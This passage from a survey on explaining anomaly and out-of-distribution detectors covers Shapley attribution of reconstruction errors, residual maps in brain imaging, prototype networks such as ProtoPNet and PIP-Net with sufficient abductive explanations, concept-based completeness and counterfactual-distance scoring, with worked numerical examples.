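This advice is sensible for a factory, but both numbers in (4, 0) may be well within their normal ranges, with only their combination unusual. The method does not work for photographs, because a pixel in an ordinary street scene can have almost any value.

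### Sharing out the error with Shapley values

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) addresses the same problem, that a large error on one variable may come from another. It uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the variables and the winnings are the reconstruction error. The calculation starts with every variable unknown, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected error. A variable's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders.

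The result depends heavily on the assumptions made about the variables still unknown. Takeishi assumes that normal data follow a bell curve in many dimensions, which lets him compute the likely values of the unknown variables from the known ones. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, fills in the unknown variables from other examples, as if they had no connection with the known ones. Takeishi objects that the connections between variables are what make reconstruction error useful for detection.

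The averaging autoencoder shows how much this matters. Suppose that its two numbers normally have mean 0, variance 4 and correlation 0.9, and that the input is (4, 0):

| | Unknown number estimated from the known one | Unknown number treated as unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error, neither number known | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected error, only the 4 known | 0.46 | 10 |
| Expected error, only the 0 known | 0.38 | 2 |
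| Error, both known | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley value of the 4 | 3.84 | 7.8 |
| Shapley value of the 0 | 3.76 | −0.2 |

Taking the correlation into account divides the error almost equally between the two numbers, which is reasonable when either could be wrong. Ignoring the correlation assigns all the error to the 4, only because 4 is further from the average. That would be correct if the first sensor had failed, but badly misleading if the second had.

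Takeishi tested his method on the specifications of 387 cars, with 11 variables such as price, weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, he replaced one value of a test car with the highest value of that variable in the test set. The changed variable had the largest raw error in 31.6% of trials and the largest Shapley value in 48.4%. It was among the top three by raw error in 60.5% of trials and by Shapley value in 80.1%. In one trial he changed the car's weight, but engine size had the largest raw error.

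Even the better method put the wrong variable first more than half the time. Some of these trials were probably impossible to get right, since a car that already has nearly the highest value hardly changes. On ten real anomaly datasets, where nobody knew the true causes, raw errors and Shapley values mostly agreed, with typical correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. Raw errors may therefore be adequate for many datasets, but an operator can't tell from the bars whether the current case is an exception.

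Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, apply kernel SHAP to autoencoders of any kind. Their method works in three steps:

1. Select the variables with the largest reconstruction errors, enough to cover a chosen share of the total.
2. For each of these, use kernel SHAP to estimate how much every other variable influenced its reconstructed value, compared with a background set of 200 ordinary examples.
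3. Colour the influences red if they pushed the reconstruction away from the true value and blue if they pushed it towards it.

This gives an operator more information than a bar chart does. If a prescription is flagged because the amount of a painkiller is large, the display can also show that the patient's youth and good health led the autoencoder to reconstruct a smaller amount. But the method starts from the raw errors, and step 2 relies on the assumption Takeishi criticises.

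Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which x₅ = x₁ + x₂, and made 5,000 anomalies by breaking this relation or a similar one. One of their autoencoders computes its output for x₁ as x₅ − x₂, so a change to x₅ produces an error on the intact x₁, a clear example of smearing. They counted an explanation as correct if it listed x₁, x₂ and x₅. All but seven explanations met this standard, and those seven also met it with a larger background set. The standard is generous, though, because it doesn't require the method to single out the variable they had changed.

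In a test on credit card data, the variables that SHAP selected did only slightly better than randomly selected ones. Replacing the values of SHAP's variables with average values reduced the mean error of 400 anomalies from 0.0252 to 0.0173, while doing the same with random variables reduced it to 0.0181.

### Beyond linear models

Alcala and Qin prove their theorem only for linear models, and Van den Kerkhof and colleagues also derive their smearing formulas for linear models. Takeishi can compute his expected errors exactly only because PCA is linear and he assumes a normal distribution. He leaves nonlinear models to later work.

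The theorem, stated in words, still holds in part for any autoencoder. If the fault-free input would have had no error, resetting the faulty variable removes all the error, so no other correction can do better. However, real fault-free inputs have some error, and a nonlinear network offers no simple formula for the best correction, so software has to search for it. Resetting the wrong variable might also move the input into one of the spurious low-error regions that Bouman and Heskes found. Photographs pose a larger difficulty because each variable is a single pixel, and an umbrella covers hundreds or thousands of pixels. Alcala and Qin's method can reset a group of variables together, but someone has to propose the group first.

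ARCANA, a method developed for autoencoders that monitor wind turbines, looks for the group automatically. As *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) describes it, the software searches for a corrected input x′ that minimises

(1 − α) · ½‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² + α · Σ_i |x′_i − x_i|

Here AE(x′) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x′. The left-hand term rewards a correction that the autoencoder can reconstruct, and the right-hand term penalises changes, favouring corrections that alter only a few variables. *Anomaly Detection and Interpretation using Multimodal Autoencoder and Sparse Optimization* (2018) had used a similar search for computer networks. According to the survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), ARCANA identified relevant turbine sensors even in a case where their reconstruction errors did not stand out.

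*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly argues that a correction should change few variables, because altering every signal at once dilutes the explanation. For a machine with an unbalanced rotor, its method selected only two accelerometer signals.

These searches assume that a fault affects only a few variables. They would fail on the double fault above, because resetting sensor 3 by 1.5 is a smaller change than resetting the two faulty sensors by 3 each.

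Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, ran the most direct test of smearing in a nonlinear autoencoder. The autoencoder had learned normal database activity, described by 21 features. The researchers took normal records and corrupted one feature in each by setting it to zero, giving it a random value, or searching for a value that increased the other features' errors but not its own. They compared raw errors with SHAP and with their own method, which passes the error back through the network layer by layer to the input.

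Raw errors did well when the corruption was zero or random, and poorly when the researchers had chosen it to cause smearing. SHAP and relevance propagation did well in all three cases. These results show that severe smearing is possible in a nonlinear autoencoder, though perhaps uncommon unless someone searches for corruptions that cause it, as an attacker who wanted to mislead an operator would have reason to do.

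### Large errors when nothing is wrong

Bars have different lengths even on an ordinary day, as Alcala and Qin point out, because the model reconstructs some variables less accurately than others. A fault in a sensor with a usually short bar may go unnoticed beside a noisy sensor that is working normally. The usual remedy is to compare each error with its own normal range. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, do this for industrial control systems, and also take account of which errors normally rise together:

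e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the residuals during normal training data.

This works only while the normal range stays the same. On SWaT, a water-treatment dataset, the threshold for each of five detectors was set so that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. For four of the detectors, about 80% of the normal test data then exceeded the threshold, although no attack was under way. For the fifth, 1.3% did. An operator using one of the four would see large errors most of the time, only because the plant no longer ran quite as it had during training.

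Updating the reference with recent data helped in some cases and harmed others, partly because updates during a long attack can make the attack count as normal. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with constant updates. It rose to 0.809 when Shi and colleagues used a simple check for persistently high errors to decide where to update.

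Locating the cause is still difficult with newer methods. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, note that detecting an attack on a plant does not identify which sensor or actuator the attacker manipulated. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for 36 attacks in SWaT. In 14 of them, the method's three highest-ranked variables included none of the manipulated ones.

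### Tests on images

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared residual maps with relevance propagation on photographs of damaged products. They measured average precision, which is high when the brightest pixels lie on the damage. Over all damage types, residual maps scored 0.298 and relevance propagation up to 0.328, so neither was good. Which method did better depended on the type of damage. For misplaced transistors, relevance propagation scored 0.888 and the residual map 0.494, but for holes in hazelnuts, relevance propagation scored 0.240 and the residual map 0.455. The residual maps were often bright along the borders of undamaged parts, as with the bottle whose anomaly score came from its edge.

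For brain scans there is a much larger test. Frotscher and colleagues trained several detectors on scans of about 3,000 healthy people and tested them on scans showing tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and other damage. Their *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) reports how well the marked regions overlapped with the lesions that experts had outlined, using the Dice score:

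Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of marked region + size of lesion)

The scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65. If the marked region is the same size as the lesion, a score of 0.65 means that 65% of the region lies on the lesion. Reconstruction methods, especially those related to diffusion models, did best overall, so residual maps are a serious option here. But these methods often missed small and faint lesions, and most did worse on large lesions when the scans came from unfamiliar scanners.

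The detectors also marked healthy tissue as abnormal, and did so more in older people and in men. A bright region may therefore reflect normal ageing. The most accurate detectors generally had the smallest biases. Most of the methods did almost as well when trained on just 3% of the healthy scans.

Frotscher and colleagues consider two assumptions behind residual maps a major cause of these problems. One is that a model trained on healthy scans always produces a healthy reconstruction. The other is that the difference between scan and reconstruction is suitable for locating disease, even though it compares each pixel without considering its surroundings.

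A Dice score can't reveal why a detector marked healthy tissue. Smearing, scanner noise and ordinary anatomy would all lower it in the same way, and *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* adds that a good Dice score doesn't ensure that the reconstruction preserves healthy tissue. Simulated disease allows a more precise analysis, because the original healthy scan h is available. The residual then splits into two parts:

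x − x̂ = (x − h) + (h − x̂)

The difference between the input x and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of x − h, which is the disease, and h − x̂, which is the model's error, where h is the same patient's healthy scan. A perfect residual map would contain only the disease. In the brain PET experiments of *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models*, the model's error hid mild disease. When the disease was severe, the model could no longer recover the healthy scan completely, so its error grew too. The map of a severely ill patient therefore shows an abnormality that is easy to notice, but part of it is model error.

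*BrainNorm* (2026) argues that pixel differences also mix signs of disease with imaging noise, and compares learned representations of brain regions instead. This might give steadier scores, but it loses the pixel-by-pixel map.

Finally, the map that a doctor sees may not be the raw difference. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Diseases in the Female Pelvis* (2026) suppresses the smallest fifth of the differences, a cut-off chosen because it gave the best detection results. It then multiplies the rest by a mask centred on the uterus, squares the result and smooths it. The mask makes sense if disease is most likely in the centre, but 60 pixels away it reduces a difference to 14% of its size, and squaring then leaves less than 2% of the brightness that the same difference would have had in the middle. A doctor who didn't know about the mask could easily mistake a dark margin for healthy tissue.

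## What does a prototype explain?

A prototype display compares an input with a typical example, rather than with the model's reconstruction of the input as a residual map does. The explanation implied by the display is that the model classified the input as a person, for example, because it resembles the person in the prototype. How much this comparison explains depends on where the prototype image comes from, and researchers use "prototype" for images with three different origins.

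### Three things called prototypes

A decoded prototype is a learned latent point that a decoder turns into a picture, as in ProtoDistVAE and the digit classifier of Li and colleagues. The picture plays no part in the decision and can mislead readers about the prototype's role. In the digit classifier, one prototype decodes into a 2, but its distance from the encoded input affects the scores for 7 and 8 more strongly than the score for 2. The pictures also depend on the training term that keeps prototypes close to training examples. Without this term, the decoded prototypes of a car-image classifier no longer looked like real images.

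A patch prototype is part of a training photograph. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the idea with ProtoPNet, which they tested on photographs of 200 bird species. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of latent vectors.
2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet computes the similarity to all 49 vectors, using the same formula as ProtoVAE, and keeps the highest value. This is the prototype's activation.
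3. It multiplies each activation by a weight for each class and adds up the results to get the class scores.

Each species has ten prototypes, so the network has 2,000. They start as free vectors, but training then replaces each one with the nearest latent vector from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype is then the latent vector of a real patch, so no decoder is needed. The user sees a rectangle cut from that photograph, around the area where the prototype's activation is strongest. The rectangle plays no part in the decision, and it can mislead. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a case where the network responded to irrelevant background but the rectangle also included part of the main subject.

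The last kind is a training example that software retrieves after the decision by finding the latent representation most similar to the input's. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, object that such an example plays no part in the prediction. Its similarity to the input also doesn't show how much the model used the same features for both images.

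| | What enters the decision | What is only displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded prototype | Distances to all prototypes, and usually learned weights | The decoder's picture |
| Patch prototype | Highest similarity to each prototype, and the weights | The rectangle from a training photograph |
| Example fetched afterwards | Nothing | The whole example |

A fetched example does count if the detector computes its score from it, as D2Neighbors does with the most similar training photographs.

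### The case for building prototypes in

ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to classify. Chen and colleagues contrast this with explanations fitted to a finished network, which they argue don't show how the network reached its decision. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head has a similarity of 6.5 to one prototype and its wing 4.4 to another, and both numbers go into the score for that species. A heatmap could show that the head mattered, but not which known head it resembled. Experts often reason this way too, as when a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives a similar example of a ProtoPNet explanation, that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one.

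Adding prototypes had little effect on accuracy. On the bird images, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks.

Real patches also avoid the problems of a weak decoder. Chong and colleagues trained several networks on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and classrooms. The design with decoded prototypes was only 54.2% accurate, and its prototypes resembled no training image. ProtoPNet, which uses real patches, was 82.5% accurate.

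ProtoPNet therefore does well on two of the tests applied earlier to reconstructions. It computes the class from the similarities, and changing a prototype can change the class. The remaining test is whether another input could have the same explanation but receive a different decision.

### Two penguins with the same explanation

It could, as Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with an invented example. A small ProtoPNet tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. (The names in the table are for the reader's benefit, since a real network has only vectors.)

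| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, photograph A | Activation, photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the emperor score is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal score is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network classifies it as "royal". For photograph B, the royal score is still 115 but the emperor score is 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network classifies it as "emperor".

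If the display shows only the most active prototype, it shows the royal beak with an activation of 8 both times. "It has a royal beak" is therefore a weak reason for the first answer, because it is equally true of a bird that the network classifies as an emperor.

Showing all the evidence for "royal" wouldn't help, because the three prototypes with any weight for that class have the same activations in both photographs. Only the evidence for the rival class differs, and a display of reasons for the winning class leaves that evidence out.

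### How to build a sufficient explanation

Soria and colleagues want explanations that rule this out. Their abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an input's latent representation such that every input for which those facts hold receives the same class. In symbols, if v is the input, f the encoder, c the predicted class and φ the condition that the facts express, then

for every input x: φ(f(x), f(v)) ⇒ class(x) = c

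The explanation is minimal if dropping any one fact would break the guarantee.

The simplest way to build a sufficient list of prototypes is to add them from the most active down. The listed activations are known exactly, and every unlisted activation must lie between zero and the lowest listed one because the list is in order. For each rival class, the algorithm then constructs the worst case by setting unlisted prototypes that favour the rival to their maximum and those that favour the predicted class to zero. If the predicted class still wins, the list is sufficient. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the next prototype.

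For photograph A, this takes two rounds:

| Listed prototypes | Limit for the others | Worst-case emperor score | Worst-case royal score | Class guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak (8) | 8 | 216 | 120 | No |
| Royal beak (8), emperor neck patch (3) | 3 | 81 | 95 | Yes |

The second prototype on the list is evidence for the wrong bird, but it is included because its low activation limits the activation of every prototype below it, including the emperor beak. A sufficient explanation can therefore differ a good deal from a list of reasons in favour of the decision. The explanation for photograph B needs four of the five prototypes, because the royal crests have so much weight that "emperor" is not certain until their activation is known.

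A second algorithm uses geometry. If a latent vector z lies at a known distance from prototype p, and the distance from p to another prototype q is also known, the triangle inequality limits the distance from z to q:

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

The algorithm adds pairs, each consisting of a latent vector and a prototype, until these limits guarantee the class. It then removes every pair it can without losing the guarantee. Neither algorithm needs the computationally intensive solvers that formal pixel-based explanations rely on.

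### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ten prototypes per class and counted how many of the most active ones they had to list:

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | Needed on average | When the class was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
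| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

ProtoPNet usually shows ten. That was enough for a typical digit, but on average it was far too few for a bird.

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations are misleading for the networks they used. This is probably too strong for the cars, because many of them could have needed ten or fewer even with an average of 12.3 for correct answers. The algorithm also covers every combination of activations within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce, so a shorter list might be enough for all real images, though nobody can tell whether ten prototypes are enough by looking at them.

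On CIFAR-10, where the network produced one latent vector per image, the geometric algorithm needed an average of 8.7 distances to guarantee the class. On CUB200, with 49 vectors per image, it needed an average of 10,653 pairs, and all 98,000 when the network's answer was wrong. Soria and colleagues concede that people can't use explanations this large, but they regard the size as a finding about prototype networks rather than a flaw in the method.

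On every dataset whose sample included wrong answers, those answers needed longer lists than correct ones. This is probably because the runner-up often scores nearly as high when the network is wrong, so the algorithm has to fix more activations to rule it out. Soria and colleagues suggest that explanation length could measure uncertainty, and cite earlier work that used it to detect OOD inputs. If wrong answers need longer lists only because the scores are close, a confidence score might provide much the same information with less computation.

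A follow-up, *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026), shows that the number of prototypes needed depends heavily on the network's design. It extends the method to networks that measure similarity by angles, bell curves or shares of a fixed total. On CUB200, a newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, while PIP-Net needed only 18 and was almost as accurate (82.7% against 83.9%). In PIP-Net, most prototypes have zero weight for most classes and none has a negative weight, so many of the unlisted prototypes can't affect the result.

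PIP-Net's advantage varies. Its average of 18 prototypes had a standard deviation of 38, so some birds needed far more. On photographs of pets, explanations that listed the most active prototypes needed 131 of them for PIP-Net and 99 for ProtoPNet. Another algorithm, designed for sparse weights, reduced PIP-Net's number to 30.

### From classes to flags

All these results concern which class the network chooses. The guarantees hold for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, so they can't show whether an input is familiar. If a mug with a penguin painted on it produced a royal-beak activation of 8, a neck-patch activation of 3 and nothing higher than 3 elsewhere, the network would be guaranteed to classify it as a royal penguin.

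The method of reasoning does carry over. Take a detector that flags an input when it is far from every prototype:

S(x) = min over j of d(z, p_j), with a flag if S(x) ≥ τ

The detector accepts an input if at least one prototype is within the threshold, so the distance to that prototype is enough to explain the decision. It flags an input only if all the prototypes are outside the threshold, which a picture of the nearest one can't establish.

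Suppose that the person and train prototypes are 8 units apart and the threshold is 5:

| What the operator knows | Distance to the train prototype | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from the person prototype | 5 to 11 | Accept, guaranteed |
| 6 from the person prototype | 2 to 14 | Could be either |
| 6 from the person prototype, which is the nearest | 6 to 14 | Flag, guaranteed |
| 30 from the person prototype | 22 to 38 | Flag, guaranteed |

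The second and third rows differ because "nearest" means the software has checked every other prototype. A display that gives the nearest prototype, its distance and the threshold is therefore sufficient for this detector. The picture alone is not sufficient, because it is the same whether the input is 3 units away or 6. The last row shows that far OOD inputs can be easier to explain, since one very large distance may be enough to show that the input is beyond the threshold for every prototype.

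Even a sufficient explanation of this kind leaves out what in the image makes it so far from the prototypes. If the detector also uses reconstruction error, as ProtoDistVAE does, closeness to a prototype no longer guarantees that the detector will accept the input.

### Prototypes that detect outliers

Chong and colleagues built a network that uses the same prototypes for its class and its outlier score. It learns partly from the answers of an existing classifier, which they call the teacher, so they call it a student network. Its prototypes are whole training images. After each round of training, the algorithm replaces the 30% that contribute least with other training images of the same classes. The outlier score comes from the k′ highest similarities u, whatever their class:

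o(x) = 1 − (1/k′) Σ u_k

With k′ = 1, the nearest prototype and its similarity determine the score. With k′ = 2, an input with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 gets the same score, 0.4, as one with similarities of 0.6 and 0.6, so the nearest prototype alone no longer explains the score.

The researchers compared several values of k′. These are AUROC values for the simplest version of the network, which had 100 prototypes for scenes and 40 for microscope images of tissue:

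| Normal images | Outliers | Nearest prototype | 20 nearest | All prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Photographs of flowers | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.739 |
| Scenes | Scenes with altered colours | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Tissue | Tissue with altered colours | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.820 |

On the tissue images, the nearest prototype was misleading. A recoloured image was usually more similar to its nearest prototype than a normal image was to its own, so an operator shown that prototype would have seen a reassuringly good match. Only the average similarity over all 40 prototypes showed that the recoloured images were unusual. However, using all the prototypes was the worst choice for scenes. On the recoloured tissue, a more complex version of the network stayed below 0.33 however many prototypes the researchers used.

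*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which works with an already trained classifier. PCX first computes how much each unit in one layer contributed to each prediction, treating each unit as a "concept", such as feathers or the colour red. For each class, it then fits a mixture of bell curves to these lists of contributions. The centre of each curve is a prototype, which represents a typical way of arriving at that class. The centre usually matches no actual image, so PCX shows the closest training example as an illustration but does not use it to compute the score.

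The OOD score is high when a prediction's concept contributions are improbable under the curves of its predicted class. PCX also subtracts the prototype's contributions from those of the new image to show which concepts the classifier used more or less than usual. In one flamingo image, water contributed more than usual and redness less. This comparison comes closer to explaining why an input is unusual than a picture of a typical flamingo would.

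The concept that differs most from the prototype can contribute less to the score than others, because the score also depends on how much each concept normally varies. Suppose that the contribution of water is 3 above the prototype, with a variance of 9, and that of redness is 1 below it, with a variance of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated, they add 3²/9 = 1 and 1²/0.1 = 10 to the squared distance, so redness raises the score more despite its smaller difference. Dreyer and colleagues describe how to account for this variation. They tested whether the prototypes were faithful by removing important concepts and measuring the effect on the class score, which doesn't test the explanation of a flag.

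For classifiers of bird species, PCX detected OOD images with an average AUROC of 98.0% across four datasets, compared with 92.0% for class confidence and 80.8% for the Mahalanobis score. A simpler version, which uses the distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class, reached 97.1%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an established method without built-in explanations slightly outperformed PCX.

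PCX can also explain a miss. It accepted a blurry photograph of a scene that the classifier had labelled "Windsor tie", and comparing the photograph with the prototype showed that blur was the most relevant concept in both. Many training images of ties were low-resolution, so the classifier had learned to associate blur with ties. The nearest prototype was good evidence of a fault in the model because the match made no sense to a person.

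### Does the model's similarity match ours?

An operator who compares an input with a prototype assumes that the network matches them for the same reasons a person would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on ProtoPNet in both directions.

Researchers looked for image patches that the network treats as similar but people don't. They took correctly classified photographs of birds and altered the pixels in a small area to move a prototype's strongest match to a clearly wrong place. No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little for anyone to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the photograph before the change and the stomach afterwards, with an even higher similarity. The network still classified the species correctly, although its explanation was now wrong.

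For the opposite direction, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from different sources. They then tested the network on photographs of those species with and without compression. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but without compression the similarity to the prototype fell sharply, and accuracy fell too. The network had evidently learned to use the compression artefacts, but a person could not tell this from the displayed prototypes.

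The paper illustrates both effects with examples and doesn't report how often they occur in practice. Deliberately chosen noise can fool most neural networks, so the stomach result mainly matters if someone might attack the system. The JPEG result is more worrying for a detector in ordinary service, because if a railway replaced its cameras or changed their compression settings, latent distances could grow and cause flags on images that look normal beside their prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. They describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

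Even without noise, a prototype may not correspond to anything a person would name. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) warns that prototypes may capture recurring visual patterns instead of human concepts, because training doesn't specify which concepts to learn. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from artificial bird images in which one prototype stood for both a red wing with a leg and a leg alone. Its method lets users split such prototypes, but accuracy fell as they split more of them. Prototypes also tend to converge on the single most distinctive region of a class, according to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), so ten prototypes for a bird might all show its head.

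Some newer designs choose prototypes that look more like the input. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports an average improvement in resemblance of 17% over the best earlier method on five datasets. It measures resemblance with LPIPS and a similar index because collecting human judgments was not feasible, but LPIPS scores match those judgments only moderately well. A closer resemblance should make the display easier to read, but it doesn't show that the network relied on what the two images visibly share. In the JPEG experiment, the compressed photographs and their prototypes also looked alike.

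## Which other explanations come closer to the decision?

A prototype can resemble the input closely and still not show why the detector flagged it. Some researchers therefore start from the decision. They rebuild the detector's score from features that people can name, search for a change that would undo the flag, or design a detector whose score a person can read directly. Some of these explanations help to produce the flag, while others come afterwards:

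| Explanation | What the operator sees | Does it help to produce the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | How strongly the image shows features such as "furry dog skin" | No, only a copy of the detector uses them |
| Counterfactual | A changed input, or a training image that stands in for one | Usually not, but one detector computes its score from counterfactuals |
| Rule | The rule that the input breaks | Yes, if it breaks one |
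| Statistical test | Similar training images, with heatmaps | The distances to those images do, the heatmaps do not |
| Learned heatmap | A map of unfamiliar regions | Yes, its average is the score |

### Rebuilding the score from concepts

Choi and colleagues explain detectors that work alongside an image classifier. Their concepts are directions in the classifier's latent space, and people name them by looking at the image patches that match each direction best. The method tests whether the concepts are enough to run the detector:

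1. The classifier's earlier layers turn the image into a latent representation φ(x), with one vector for each position in the image.
2. Multiplying φ(x) by a matrix C, whose columns are up to 100 concept directions, gives a score for each concept at each position.
3. A small network g turns the concept scores back into a full latent representation.
4. The classifier's remaining layers and the detector run on this rebuilt version as if it were the original.

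If the detector still separates ID from OOD images, the concepts have kept what it needs. Detection completeness measures how much of its performance survives:

completeness = (AUROC through the concepts − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

The numerator uses the highest AUROC that any network g can achieve. The numerator and denominator both subtract 0.5, the AUROC of guessing. If a detector's AUROC is 0.90 and falls to 0.80 through the concepts, the score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, so the concepts preserve three quarters of the detector's advantage over guessing.

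This doesn't mean that the two versions agree on three quarters of the inputs. AUROC depends only on how OOD scores rank against ID scores, and even a completeness of 1 allows complete disagreement. Here the threshold is 4.5:

| Image | Original score | Decision | Score through concepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 1 | accept | 5 | flag |
| B (ID) | 5 | flag | 1 | accept |
| C (OOD) | 4 | accept | 8 | flag |
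| D (OOD) | 8 | flag | 4 | accept |

In both versions, the OOD image has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so both AUROCs are 0.75 and the completeness is 1, even though using the concepts reverses every decision.

Choi and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. An earlier method had learned concepts that preserved a classifier's accuracy, but a detector running on them produced a clearly different spread of scores. They therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the two scores of each image. Another penalty keeps the rebuilt latent representation close to the original, and a third term pushes the concept scores of flagged and accepted images apart. The two spreads then matched much better. (That is encouraging but not conclusive, since the two sets of scores in the table have identical spreads.)

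One study tested five detectors on a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, using photographs of places as OOD images. Concepts learned for the classifier alone preserved at least 97% of its advantage over guessing, but their detection completeness was only 0.67 to 0.77. Training the concepts for the detector as well raised it to between 0.94 and 0.97. The increase was larger on pictures of textures, from about 0.6 to about 0.94. Features that explain the predicted class well can therefore be poor explanations of why an input was flagged as OOD, which is a reason not to reuse a classifier's explanations for its detector.

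The user sees a bar chart of the five concepts that matter most for the predicted class, next to the average for images that the detector correctly accepts. One detector accepted an OOD photograph that the classifier had labelled "collie". The chart showed "furry dog skin" at the level usual for collies, and the photograph did contain such fur, so the mistake was understandable. But the completeness figure applies to the full set of concepts together with g, so the five in the chart can leave out whatever pushed the score past the threshold, just as ten prototypes were usually too few to guarantee a bird's species.

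The method also needs OOD images for training. Choi and colleagues used 30,000 photographs containing no animals from the 50 classes, although artificially altered training images worked almost as well for the one detector they tried. Pushing flagged and accepted images further apart makes their bars easier to distinguish, but pushing them too far lowered completeness and left fewer patches that clearly matched each concept, so the chart's labels became less meaningful.

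### Which decision does a counterfactual change?

A counterfactual for a flagged input would show how the input had to differ for the detector to accept it. This is close to what an operator wants to know, but many counterfactuals change a decision other than the detector's.

The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* uses counterfactuals that change the predicted class. Its score is

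score = average over every other class y of ‖z_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

z is the input's latent representation in the classifier's second-to-last layer, z_y is a nearby point that the classifier assigns to class y, and μ is the average of the training data. The simplest version takes z_y from the nearest training image of class y. OOD inputs tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where a small change is enough to alter the label, so this method flags inputs with low scores.

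The AUROC was 93.50% on CIFAR-10, 97.05% on CIFAR-100 and 92.55% on a set of 200 ImageNet classes, each averaged over four OOD datasets. The best of eight rival methods did about as well on CIFAR-10 (93.36%), but none of them exceeded 83% on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests that using distances to more boundaries makes the score more accurate. The search method also matters, since the one that scored highest on CIFAR-10 came second on CIFAR-100.

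These counterfactuals help to produce the score, but they don't show what change would make the detector accept the image. Suppose the detector flags an image that the classifier labels "train". The smallest change that turns the label into "person" puts the image just across the boundary, where a tiny change would turn the label back. Being so close to the boundary tends to lower the score, so the detector might well flag the counterfactual too. A training image of a person is less likely to be flagged, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the detector will accept it.

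The counterfactual distances also don't determine the decision by themselves. Suppose two inputs each have counterfactuals 2 and 4 units away, an average of 3. If the first input is 5 units from μ and the second is 10, their scores are 3/5 = 0.6 and 3/10 = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the first and flags the second.

The paper proposes showing the operator the nearest training images from the predicted class and from the other classes. In one example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3, although the 8 was closer to the training 2s than to the training 3s. In another, it labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the closest images from other classes were 5s, so a person could have recovered the right answer from them. The images from other classes can be the same counterfactuals used in the score, but the score does not use those from the predicted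 class. The paper acknowledges that the practical value of the explanations is hard to assess from such case studies.

### Counterfactuals aimed at the flag

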